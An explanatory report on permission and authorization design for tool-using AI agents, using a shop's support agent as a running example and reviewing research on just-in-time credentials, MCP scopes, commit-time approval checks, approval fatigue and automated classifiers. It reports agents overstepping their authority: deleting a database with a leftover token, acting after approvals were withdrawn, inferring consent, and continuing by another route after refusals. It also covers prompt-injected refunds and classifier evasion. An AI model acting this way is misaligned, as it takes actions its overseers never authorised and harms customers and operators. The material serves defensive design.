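An agent needs a credential to request access before it has been given any. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls this the "bootstrap paradox" and resolves it by separating the agent's identity from its authority to act. The identity credential should only let the agent request access. The agent holds this credential all day, so any authority attached to it would be a standing permission. If the credential also allowed refunds, a misled agent could issue them without going through the issuer's checks. With the two separated, a thief who stole the identity credential could still pose as the agent and request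 permission to issue refunds, but would face the same checks.

Many existing just-in-time products are looser than this. According to *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), they typically verify a person's identity or an approval ticket and then open a session for a limited time. A half-hour session with general refund authority, for example, would still cover every order in the shop. The paper's design instead ties each credential to one signed description of an action.

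### From 1,440 minutes to four

Suppose the agent issues eight refunds a day and holds refund authority for 30 seconds each time, or four minutes a day in total. With a standing permission, it would hold that authority for all 1,440 minutes of the day, which is 360 times as long.

Shortening a credential's lifetime helps most when someone steals the credential or leaves it exposed. If the token that PocketOS's agent found had expired when Crane finished working on web domains, the agent could not have used it to delete the database.

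But the risk doesn't fall 360-fold, because the four minutes come just after the agent has read a complaint about money, when a planted instruction is most likely to ask for a refund. Four minutes is also long enough for an agent with general refund authority to do damage. It could issue 240 refunds at one per second, and PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds. If a stranger is influencing the agent, limiting the credential to £18 on order 4471 matters more than limiting it to 30 seconds.

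Once the agent has opened a customer's record, the contents stay in the text it works from, even after its permission to read the record is withdrawn. So the shop also has to control where the agent can send that information, or start a new session.

### MCP's progressive scopes

The Model Context Protocol project's security guidance recommends starting with minimal scopes for low-risk operations, such as finding and reading things. When the agent first attempts a more powerful operation, the server rejects the request and names the required scope. The agent's software then requests a new token from the authorization server. The guidance also advises servers to log each increase in scope.

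This is just-in-time access only in how permissions are granted, because the protocol has no step for giving a scope back. Under the 28 July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol specification, the agent's software should request its earlier scopes together with the new ones so that it doesn't lose permissions it needs for other operations. The support agent might begin with "tickets:read", add "orders:read" for a late parcel and then add "refunds:write" for a double charge. Its new token would carry all three scopes, so the agent could still issue refunds while handling the next ticket.

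The guidance also lets servers request more scopes than the current operation needs. Its recommended approach includes related scopes that are often used together, and its "extended" approach adds scopes the agent may need soon. Both reduce interruptions but grant some permissions early. The same page lists bundling unrelated privileges to avoid future prompts as a common mistake, so server developers have to judge which scopes are related.

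Support for the process may be uneven too. In *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* (2026), a user of the coding tool Cursor reported having to log out and repeat the whole consent process to add a scope, though this is a single report about a version from February. When an agent runs without a user, there may be nobody to consent. The Model Context Protocol specification allows software acting on its own behalf to abandon a request as soon as a server refuses it.

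If the shop wants refund authority to end after each refund, it will have to arrange that itself, for example by keeping "refunds:write" out of the agent's token and letting the issuer handle refunds separately.

### Ending access when a subtask ends

A time limit is a rough guess at how long the agent will need a permission. PORTICO, the system that *Lingering Authority* introduces for coding agents, instead ends a grant when the work that justified it is finished. Someone first writes a task contract listing what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, which events end each grant, and what it may never do.

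In the paper's main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one file and carry it over to a second. It starts with access to the first file and its tests. When it reaches the second file, it asks for access, and PORTICO issues a capability token for that file. When the tests pass, PORTICO withdraws the token and refuses any attempt to reuse it. PORTICO runs the tests itself, and the model's statement that the work is finished neither ends nor extends a grant. Similarly, the shop should end refund access when the payment service records the refund, not when the agent reports that the ticket is resolved.

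The researcher compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both versions completed all ten tasks. Afterwards, the agent could reopen the extra file in all ten runs without withdrawal and in none with PORTICO. In six scripted cases, an agent tried to write to a file after its reason for access had ended. All six writes succeeded without withdrawal, and none did with PORTICO. These results show that the mechanism works, but they largely follow from the design and don't show how often agents misuse leftover access in practice.

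The cost of withdrawal is more informative. On 37 coding tasks, each run five times, many needed files outside the agent's initial access:

| Arrangement | Runs completed |
|---|---|
| Fixed list of allowed tools and files | 180 of 185 (97%) |
| PORTICO with temporary grants | 161 of 185 (87%) |
| PORTICO with the initial permissions only | 21% |

Temporary grants let agents do most, but not all, of the work that a narrow starting grant would have blocked. In a further 42 runs on real software projects, agents completed 31 with PORTICO and all 42 when grants lasted for the whole task. Some contracts ended access too early or offered no way to renew it, and some agents never asked again.

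PORTICO's contracts were written by hand, and the study didn't measure how long that took. PORTICO also protects only actions that pass through it. A shop that used this approach would need to decide what ends each kind of grant and what happens when a customer comes back an hour later about the same order.

### Checking that an approval still holds

Suppose a manager approves a refund for a lost parcel, and the parcel turns up before the agent sends the money. The approval was right when the manager gave it, but the reason for it no longer applies. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes "commit-time authorization", which checks approvals at the moment an action takes effect.

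To show that the problem occurs in real products, the study collected 17 security flaws that vendors had already fixed in OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product did something the approval didn't cover. Cursor, for instance, showed the user a command but hid some of its arguments. In the other five, something changed after the approval. For example, OpenClaw could run a script that someone had rewritten since the user approved it. Thirteen of the 17 flaws were in OpenClaw, so the sample doesn't show how common the problem is across agents.

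Under commit-time authorization, an action may go ahead only if at least one approval meets all of these conditions:

- The approval is still in force.
- The facts it depended on haven't changed.
- Any steps that had to come first are complete.
- It covers exactly this action, including the target and the amount.
- The agent is acting through a route that is still permitted.

A single approval has to meet all the conditions, because a system that checks each condition separately can combine two invalid approvals. Suppose one manager approves a refund while the parcel is missing, and then the parcel arrives and the order record is updated. A second manager approves a refund under the new record but later withdraws the approval. The first approval is still in force and the second matches the current record, so separate checks would both pass, even though no approval in force covers a refund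 for a parcel that has arrived.

Santos-Grueiro's system, CommitGate, finds an approval that meets every condition. The service that makes the change then rechecks the approval and makes the change in one indivisible step, so nothing can alter the approval in between.

In one experiment, five models worked on 18 tasks with instructions to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. Partway through, the approval or one of the facts behind it changed. The agents either got no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for checking the current status. Without CommitGate, they completed this many tasks with an unauthorised change:

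| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

Fable's totals are lower because Anthropic's system refused some of the requests. The "no signal" column makes the models look more careless than they were, since in 22 of the 36 cases they had no way to discover the change. In the other 14, where their ordinary tools could have revealed it, GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead eight times and Sonnet nine times. Notices worked well for the three strongest models. A status tool helped much less unless the model used it, and only GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always did.

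A notice can also arrive too late, so the service still has to check that the permission is valid. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet fixed bugs and tried to publish the result after someone had withdrawn permission without telling them. All 12 publications went through when nothing checked the approval, and none did when CommitGate checked it. In 11 cases with CommitGate, the agent instead published to a separately approved test site, as its instructions allowed.

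The shop could easily miss such failures if it counted only resolved tickets. Santos-Grueiro tested three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a standard test of agents: changing an address, returning an item and cancelling an order. When permission disappeared just before the first change, four of the five models went ahead in every run. The benchmark counted all of those runs as successes because it checked only the final database.

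The check is quick. When the approvals and the records were in separate services, the full process took about 47 to 57 milliseconds, and CommitGate took less than one millisecond longer than a simpler checker. But in this arrangement, the approval service issues a single-use reservation that can still work for a short time, until it expires, even if the manager withdraws the approval.

A shorter reservation narrows the gap but can block legitimate work. Across two cloud machines, about 97% of changes to separate records finished within 100 milliseconds, and practically all finished within 300. In a slower desktop set-up, the typical delay was 342 milliseconds, so a 100-millisecond limit stopped almost everything. The shop should measure how long a refund normally takes before deciding how long the credential should last.

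### Making access cost something

An agent that can request more access has little reason to limit its requests. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) proposes giving the agent a limited budget that its requests use up. Unlike PORTICO and CommitGate, this design is untested on real agents.

The agent starts with a small baseline of permissions. Its owner sets an outer limit on what it may request, and the organisation's security staff set a ceiling of operations and combinations that the agent may never have. Between the baseline and those limits, the agent can borrow permissions for a while. Each one has a price per minute, which the agent can see before it chooses:

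price = s × h × w

The weight w reflects the permission's power, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes repeated requests, including retries after an ordinary tool failure. The factor s rises as the session approaches a forbidden combination. If the ceiling is Meta's Rule of Two, s is 1.5 when the session has one of the three risky properties and 3 when it has two. The system always refuses a permission that would add the third.

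In the paper's example, a coding agent has already read public comments, which count as untrusted text. Reading a project's code uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write to the public project adds a second risky property, which doubles the multiplier s from 1.5 to 3, so reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. An agent that reads first, asks to write only when it has found the fix, and then gives up both permissions uses 93 units. Holding both permissions for 20 minutes from the start would use 240.

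These figures come from a simulation built for the paper to illustrate the idea. It assumes that the agent responds to prices, which the paper describes as an open question. In the October rerun of ToolPrivBench, labels showing each tool's privilege often only delayed the use of stronger tools, so showing an agent a price may not be enough to change its behavior much.

The budget also limits the agent whether or not it cooperates. Over any period, the sum of each borrowed permission's weight times the minutes the agent holds it can't exceed the starting budget plus refills and any extra the owner approves. How strict this limit is depends on the numbers chosen. The example starts with 600 units and adds 5 a minute, which allows up to 600 + 5 × 1,440 = 7,800 units in a day. At a weight of 3, that is 2,600 minutes of write access, or almost two write permissions held all day. The price multipliers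 would reduce this, but the shop would need a far smaller budget to limit the agent to four minutes of refund authority.

Parkinson and colleagues say that limiting exposure doesn't necessarily limit harm, since an agent can disclose data in seconds. In their simulated attack, a misled agent got access to eight private code projects before its budget ran out. The ceiling, not the budget, stopped it from publishing them. The researchers recommend that authority whose misuse can't be undone either be restricted by the ceiling or require approval for each use.

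The design would need changes for the support agent, because its ordinary work involves all three risky properties and a Rule of Two ceiling would block it. The shop would need an approved exception for each use, or a trusted program that passes on only safe fields. A stranger could also trick the agent into using up its budget, which would delay other customers' refunds.

### Standing, temporary or not at all

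The shop should first ask whether the agent needs the permission for its job. If it doesn't, a temporary grant is still over-granting. For permissions that it does need, four things matter:

- **Frequency.** If the agent uses a permission all day, repeatedly withdrawing it saves little exposure.
- **Reversibility.** The shop can correct a wrong note on a ticket, but it can't take back an email.
- **Size of harm.** An £18 mistake is tolerable, while a stolen account may not be.
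- **Cost of delay.** A customer can wait an hour for a refund more easily than the agent can wait an hour to read each ticket.

The delay depends mostly on who decides. Customers requesting eight refunds wait eight seconds in total if a program approves each in one second, but 160 minutes if a manager takes 20 minutes over each. Wrong refusals, like those of Noyan's classifier, also cause delays. Noyan's design has an observe-only mode that records what it would have blocked, and a shop could use a similar mode to count wrong refusals before they affect customers.

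*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests narrow tokens for low-risk reading, checks by the service for medium-risk operations, and fresh approval from the owner for high-risk ones, which include messages to outsiders. If the shop applied this strictly, someone would have to approve every reply the support agent writes, and frequent requests can lead people to give blanket approvals. The shop could instead use software to restrict where replies go and ask people to approve only unusual refunds.

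For the original six permissions, a reasonable set of choices would be:

| Permission | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read tickets | Standing, for tickets in the agent's queue | The agent needs it constantly |
| Read orders | Just-in-time, for the order linked to the ticket | Software can decide immediately, and other customers' orders stay closed |
| Read customer records | Just-in-time, for the linked record | Many tickets don't need it, and the shop can't undo a disclosure |
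| Issue refunds | Just-in-time, for one order and amount | The agent needs it for minutes a day, and a short wait does little harm |
| Send email | Standing for replies to the ticket's customer, no grant for other addresses | Nearly every ticket needs a reply, but not to an outsider |
| Edit customer accounts | No grant | A mistake could hand over an account, and customers can make changes after logging in |

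These choices shouldn't be permanent. Parkinson and colleagues suggest reviewing the log for permissions the agent keeps borrowing and for standing permissions it no longer uses. Frequent borrowing shows that the agent needs a permission, but not that the agent can safely hold it all the time. If double charges became common and the agent needed refund access on half its tickets, the shop might speed up the issuer's checks but still make every grant of refund access temporary.

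## Can the people who approve permissions judge them?

The shop's issuer needs a manager's approval before it releases a large refund, so the written justification for that permission will probably end with "a person approved it". The evidence suggests that approval alone is weak support. In one 2026 experiment, people who had to approve every action of a simulated agent approved 40% of the actions that went beyond the agent's task. In a test by Anthropic, paid testers caught only 14% of clearly dangerous commands.

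### Deciding what an assistant may share

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 US adults to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant made 20 decisions about sharing data with tools for travel, banking, health and other everyday purposes. They could choose "always share", "never share", or a yes or no that applied only once. Five of the 20 questions included data the tool didn't need, and every question included a warning that this could happen. The researchers asked about privacy at the start, which tends to make people more careful.

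Even so, 97.0% of participants shared something unnecessary at least once, and 91.1% withheld something necessary at least once. Nobody got every decision right, and fewer than a fifth got at least 90% of them right.

A choice was "right" if it matched the researchers' list of what each tool needs. Participants withheld their Social Security number in 46.3% of cases, which counts as granting too little when a tax tool needs it, but someone may reasonably prefer to file their taxes without an assistant. They overshared the name of a Slack workspace 88.9% of the time, which probably does little harm. The error rates therefore overstate how often people made a choice they would regret.

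Subject matter swayed people a lot. They chose "always share" for 55.6% of entertainment requests and 22.2% of financial ones. Their own idea of what the task required mattered too. Earlier in the study, participants had picked out the data they thought the assistant would need, so the researchers could compare those beliefs with the later decisions:

| Did the tool need the data? | Did the participant think so? | How often they shared it |
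|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 89% |
| Yes | No | 67% |
| No | Yes | 78% |
| No | No | 38% |

People who wrongly believed that a tool needed some data shared it about twice as often as people who knew it didn't. A manager at the shop who doesn't know whether a refund requires the full customer record is in the same position, and will probably approve access to it.

Wu and colleagues then trained software to predict each person's decisions from their earlier ones and from those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time, but always predicting "share" would have been right for the 69% of test decisions that were to share. With no history for a person, the software was right 66.9% of the time, slightly below that baseline. A few earlier answers raised its accuracy to 77.7%.

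The test also used only "always" and "never" answers and left out the cases where people wanted to be asked again, which may be the harder ones. Accuracy rose to 94.4% for the predictions the software was most confident about, but those predictions covered only a quarter of the decisions. Across all decisions, the software would have shared data in 15.2% of the cases where the person had refused.

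A perfect predictor would still copy people's mistakes. If a manager routinely grants too much, software that learns from the manager will too.

### Rules that put off the decision

People can set rules in advance to avoid repeated questions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

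One group approved or refused every action. In the second, a language model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the participant. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| Arrangement | Unrequested actions blocked | Prompts per person | Total time per person |
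|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| Model decides some, person decides the rest | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| Person sets rules first | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds, including setting rules |

After adjusting for differences between actions and the order in which people saw them, Yan estimated that the blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower with the rules than with requiring approval for every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap with the model-assisted group was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

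The rules did so little because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then said yes when the agent asked. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, participants approved 133 at the time, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The clearest case is the private-information category, where 23 of 35 people chose "ask", although a "never" rule would have blocked two unrequested actions and nothing useful. Their choice was understandable, because they couldn't have known that in advance.

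People who set rules approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that decided every action. The reason for this difference is less clear. Setting rules may have made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment can't show this. The two rates also cover different mixes of people, because those who had chosen "never" didn't see these prompts.

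Some of these approvals may not have been mistakes. Nearly everyone let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would consider helpful. But the group that decided everything still approved 32% of the other actions, and 12 of its 34 members let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, which nobody had asked it to do. No real money or files were at stake, so people might be more careful with their own. Yan also recruited extra participants for the rules group after the random assignment, though the result was similar without them.

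An "ask a manager" rule therefore postpones the shop's decision, while a rule that the payment software refuses goodwill refunds above £100 a day settles it in advance. People in all three groups felt about equally in control, so the managers' confidence in an arrangement doesn't show that it protects the shop.

### What a 93% approval rate means

People who argue that human approval doesn't work often cite a figure from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, accept 93% of permission prompts. A newer Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%.

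A high approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most requests may be proper. Suppose 95 of every 100 refund requests at the shop are justified. A manager who judges them all correctly approves 95%, and one who approves them all without reading approves 100%. The rates are close, but the second manager has let through five unjustified refunds. To tell the managers apart, the shop has to check how each one handled those five requests.

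Anthropic has since measured this more directly. It hired 1,053 testers for what they believed was an ordinary coding study, and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked it. They blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason to care about a deleted file than most developers do. The fall from 17% to 5% also may not be entirely due to fatigue, since people who click through prompts quickly may reach 50 sooner. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing manual approval with its own automated system. Still, real users would have to do very much better than the testers to be reliable approvers.

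The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. This suggests that they don't approve everything put in front of them, though plans may also give people more to disagree with. A plan also describes what the agent is trying to achieve, which is easier to judge than a single command.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates a reviewer who tires. The reviewer is reliable up to a certain number of reviews and then gets worse, until the chance of catching a dangerous action falls to 20%. If reliability starts at 100% and drops by two percentage points with each further review, it reaches 20% after 40 further reviews. A shop that sends such a reviewer more refunds to check can end up catching fewer bad ones. The simulation assumes this pattern of fatigue and doesn't measure it in people. Yan's results also suggest that reducing the number of prompts isn't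 always enough, since the model-assisted group saw 10 prompts instead of 18 but didn't block more actions.

### Careful people who approve without looking

Experienced professionals don't necessarily do better. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% said so. A careful review of the code wouldn't necessarily reveal that an agent had read a password file while writing it.

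Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users may both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. However, developers who inspected diffs, which show what changed in a file, were less likely to wave through four of the riskiest types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets.

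For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. About half of those who answered the questions on permissions (47.7%) said they read requests carefully, while a third skimmed them and a fifth approved by default. Participants said they looked more closely at unexpected requests and at requests to write, delete or gain more privileges. Familiarity and deadlines made them look less closely. One interviewee described reading nothing at all when they had three hours to deliver something. These findings are self-reported, and the survey can't establish causes.

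Salerno and colleagues conclude that software shouldn't treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the person may have been tired or facing a deadline. This is a problem for any system that learns permissions from past clicks. If the shop's manager approves 50 refunds on a busy Friday, the software shouldn't treat that as a reason to issue the 51st without approval.

### Letting a model approve

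Automated approvers replace most of these prompts with a second model that checks the agent's actions. According to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), Claude Code's version, auto mode, is now the default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Many deployers will therefore have an automated approver without having chosen one.

Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those in its project without further checks. Most other actions go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block them. Its first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and is deliberately cautious. If that stage flags an action, the second stage reasons about it before deciding. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead to a bad decision. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a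 person has to step in.

Anthropic tested each stage on ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real "overeager" actions, where an agent trying to help had gone beyond what the user authorised:

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage makes the system much less annoying, since it would wrongly block about 40 out of 10,000 harmless actions instead of 850, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine misses in 52 actions, so the true rate for actions like these could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

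In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented to it. A user who asks an agent to "clean up" proposed code changes, for instance, hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic writes that auto mode does not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

Outside testing has found worse results. Tu and Tu cite a test in which the classifier missed as many as 81% of the actions it should have blocked and 36.8% of actions fell outside its scope. The classifier checks commands but not edits to files in the agent's project, and an agent can sometimes make the same change either way.

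The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic planted in its tester study, far more than the testers did. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands it missed, so adding a tired person behind the classifier would have helped very little.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

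The classifier looks for consent in the user's messages, so the shop couldn't treat customers' tickets as user messages, just as it couldn't treat them as the task with PAuth. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) makes a similar point about customer-service agents, which serve many people and can't let any one of them decide what the agent may do. The shop would have to present its own instructions as the user's messages and the tickets as outside data.

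### What research proposes and what products offer

Michael and Roesner also compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents: the Claude and ChatGPT chatbots, ChatGPT's agent mode, and the desktop agents Claude Cowork and Codex. They looked for three qualities in the proposals. Twelve reduce users' work, for example by letting them write rules in plain language. Eleven define their rules with formal methods, such as MiniScope's solver. Twelve enforce decisions predictably, without relying on a model's judgement during enforcement. None of the 21 fully achieves all three.

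The products mostly let users choose between answering many prompts and relying on an automated reviewer they could barely control. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action covered by a permission, and users couldn't approve anything in advance. Its agent mode worked in a remote browser where users couldn't set permissions, and it could open Gmail without the permission that chat mode needed.

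A label could also be misleading. In the Claude chatbot, a tool set to "Needs approval" sometimes ran without asking anyone. When the researchers asked why it had created a draft email, Claude answered that it had inferred permission from their request. The connection log showed that no approval was required. If the shop relied on such a setting, its staff could believe that a person had approved an action when no one had.

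Most products let users adjust permissions later, while only six of the 21 proposals clearly do. However, Michael and Roesner found no way within Claude Cowork to revoke an old session's access to a folder. They examined the products in May and June 2026, and at least some have changed since, so a deployer should try the current version before relying on it.

### What an approver needs to see

Suppose the support agent wants to refund a £240 order because the parcel hasn't arrived. A prompt that asks "Allow the agent to use the refund tool?" gives the manager almost nothing to judge. A better one would show four things:

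| What the manager needs to know | What the prompt could show |
|---|---|
| The operation | Refund £240 on order 6033 to the card that paid for it. The carrier lists the parcel as lost. |
| The alternatives | Send a replacement, or wait two days for the carrier to finish searching. |
| The reach | This refund only. The approval doesn't cover other orders. |
| Whether it can be undone | The shop can't take the money back. It can stop a replacement until it ships. |

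The manager should see the operation described as concretely as a diff, along with the reason the task requires it. The reason matters because people in Wu and Yang's study shared far more data when they wrongly thought it was necessary. If the manager is approving a lasting permission rather than a single refund, the alternatives should include other minimal grants that would also work.

Showing approvers what a permission allows can reveal that it doesn't match the request. In one of Anthropic's incidents, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and it chose a role with full administrative control of the company's cloud account. A person who saw only "set up billing access" might well have approved that role.

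Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether an action can be undone and how, with stronger warnings when it can't. Deleting a file that has a backup is a much smaller decision than deleting the only copy. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests automated approvers for coding agents using software that rolls back any command the approver blocks. The shop can't roll back a refund once it's paid, so the manager has to decide beforehand.

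Better prompts may not be enough, though none of these studies tested a prompt with all four items. Yan's participants saw each action in plain language, with the recipient or the amount, and still approved many that nobody had requested. An agent can also get around the approval step, as one of Salerno's interviewees suspected when an agent carried on by another route after several refusals. The shop should let software refuse whatever a fixed rule forbids, and save the manager's attention for the few refunds that need judgement.

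The facts in the prompt should also come from the order system and the carrier, not from the agent. If a stranger's ticket has misled the agent, its explanation to the manager will be misleading too.

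## What should the written justification contain?

The shop should keep a written record for each permission, giving the reason for it, its limits, and what would show that granting it was a mistake. A manager can approve a £240 refund from the facts of one order, but the decision to let the agent issue refunds affects every order, and the shop may have to explain it months later to an auditor or a new manager.

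### Assurance cases

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already write justifications like this, called safety cases. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. "Assurance case" is the broader term, which also covers properties such as security. A case consists of a claim that is either true or false, evidence such as test results, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim.

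Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt any of the three parts. A defeater doesn't have to prove the claim false. For example, if the shop tested its agent only on English tickets, reviewers have reason to doubt the evidence that it can handle complaints in Portuguese.

Each of the four claims in a justification for permissions needs its own argument and evidence. For the refund permission, the case could look like this:

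| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can resolve double charges | It handles old complaints correctly, and new ones are similar | Results on past tickets | The payment service starts recording double charges differently |
| It needs this permission to do so | No weaker permission returns the money | The payment service's list of permissions | Another program could issue the refunds |
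| The permission is acceptable alongside the others | Nothing the agent reads or changes can create a false double charge | A diagram of what each permission can affect | A new tool lets the agent edit payment records |
| Software enforces the limit | The payment service rejects requests without a valid credential | The service's settings and a refused test request | An old administrator's token still works |

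People often leave out the argument because the conclusion seems obvious from the evidence. Suppose the agent has issued 400 refunds and no customer has complained. That is some evidence that customers who were charged twice got their money back, but it is almost no evidence about enforcement, because customers rarely complain about receiving money they weren't owed.

Traditional cases also assume that the system stays the same after approval. Lee and colleagues point out that this assumption often fails for AI applications because someone else controls the model's updates. The shop can limit this problem by noting which claims depend on the model. A new model might handle complaints worse, which would affect sufficiency, but it can't change whether the payment service rejects an invalid credential. The shop will have less to recheck after a model update if software enforces its most important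 limits.

Lee and colleagues also describe arguments by comparison, such as a claim that an AI system is no worse than whatever it replaces. The shop could compare the agent's rate of mistaken refunds with its staff's. But a similar error rate wouldn't make the two equally risky, because a misled agent with general refund authority could issue hundreds of refunds before anyone noticed. The comparison would have to include the largest possible loss as well as the average.

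### A complete entry for refunds

The entry below covers only double charges. Goodwill refunds and lost parcels need their own entries because different evidence justifies them.

| Part | Entry | Where the shop gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Task served | Return the second payment when a customer has paid twice for one order | Past tickets |
| Limit | One refund per double charge, for the exact amount, to the card that paid. At most £100 each and £500 a day. The credential works once, within 30 seconds | Past refund amounts and the managers' decision |
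| Alternatives rejected | General refund permission: covers every order. Store credit: requires permission to edit accounts. A nightly program that refunds double charges without the agent: customers wait until the next day | The payment service's documentation and the staff who handle refunds now |
| Combinations checked | With "read tickets": a stranger can ask for money, but the issuer checks only payment records. With "read orders": the agent doesn't see gift messages. No permission lets the agent change payment records | The diagram of paths from what the agent reads to what it can do |
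| Worst credible loss | £2,000 | The daily limit and the times when staff check refunds |
| Enforcement point | The payment service, which accepts only the issuer's credentials and counts the daily total itself | The service's settings |
| Approver | The finance manager | The shop's rules on who may authorise spending |
| Expiry | After 90 days, or when the model, prompt, tools or payment permissions change | The managers' decision |
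| Observation that would prove the entry wrong | The payment service pays a refund under this permission with no matching double charge, or sends it to a different card | The claims in the assurance case |

The weakest part of this entry is its argument that the agent needs the permission. If payment records are enough to confirm a double charge, a nightly program could find and refund every double charge without the agent. The shop's only objection is that customers would have to wait until the next day. The finance manager might reasonably decide that this isn't a good enough reason to grant the permission. The manager can make that judgment only because the entry lists the nightly program among the rejected alternatives.

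The £2,000 figure assumes that the issuer's check fails completely and that staff compare refunds with payment records every weekday morning. If the check failed just after Friday's comparison, the agent could use up the £500 daily limit for Friday, Saturday, Sunday and Monday before staff next compared the records. The figure also assumes that the payment service keeps the total. If the issuer kept it, one fault could disable both the check and the limit.

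"Credible" leaves room for judgement. The entry doesn't include the theft of the payment company's own administrator password, which could cost far more but has little to do with the agent. The shop should write down exclusions like this so that the approver can disagree with them.

Some losses also fall on people who never contacted the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a signals intelligence and cyber security agency, discussed an ABC News report about an AI assistant that changed a gym's bookings without approval. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list to get what its user wanted, and couldn't undo the removal. If the shop's software cancels the delivery whenever it refunds an order in full, a mistaken full refund could stop a stranger's parcel, and the entry would have to include that loss.

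The finance manager approves the entry because the finance department would bear the loss. The head of customer support would benefit from faster refunds and might accept the risk too quickly.

### Weighing lost oversight

Existing forms of justification cover different parts of this entry. Stix and colleagues advise decision-makers to restrict permissions to the minimum and to weigh the benefits and risks of reduced human oversight against those of giving the AI system more permissions.

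The refund entry should have a line saying that the arrangement saves staff time but that the shop may take longer to discover the fault that causes the double charges. When staff handled every double charge, one of them might have noticed that all the complaints came from the same checkout page. Under the entry, nobody looks at these refunds until the next weekday morning, and staff then check only that each one matches a double charge.

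Stix and colleagues also warn that future, highly advanced AI systems could manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more permissions. An easy precaution is to stop the agent from writing its own entries or renewal requests. The shop can still use activity logs as evidence, provided the agent can't edit them.

### Manifests that software can read

*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) proposes a machine-readable manifest for each MCP server. The manifest contains a short description of the server and a list of capabilities from a fixed vocabulary, such as reading files, making network connections or using the camera. When the server runs, the user specifies details such as which folder or web address it may use. The server runs inside a container, a sealed environment that blocks all other access.

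Bühler and colleagues also built a tool that writes manifests from a server's code and documentation. One model produces five drafts, and a second combines them. The tool rejects any draft that lists a capability without a written reason. The researchers compared the tool's manifests with their own for 48 popular servers. The two sets agreed on 787 of 816 capabilities (96%) and were identical for 28 servers.

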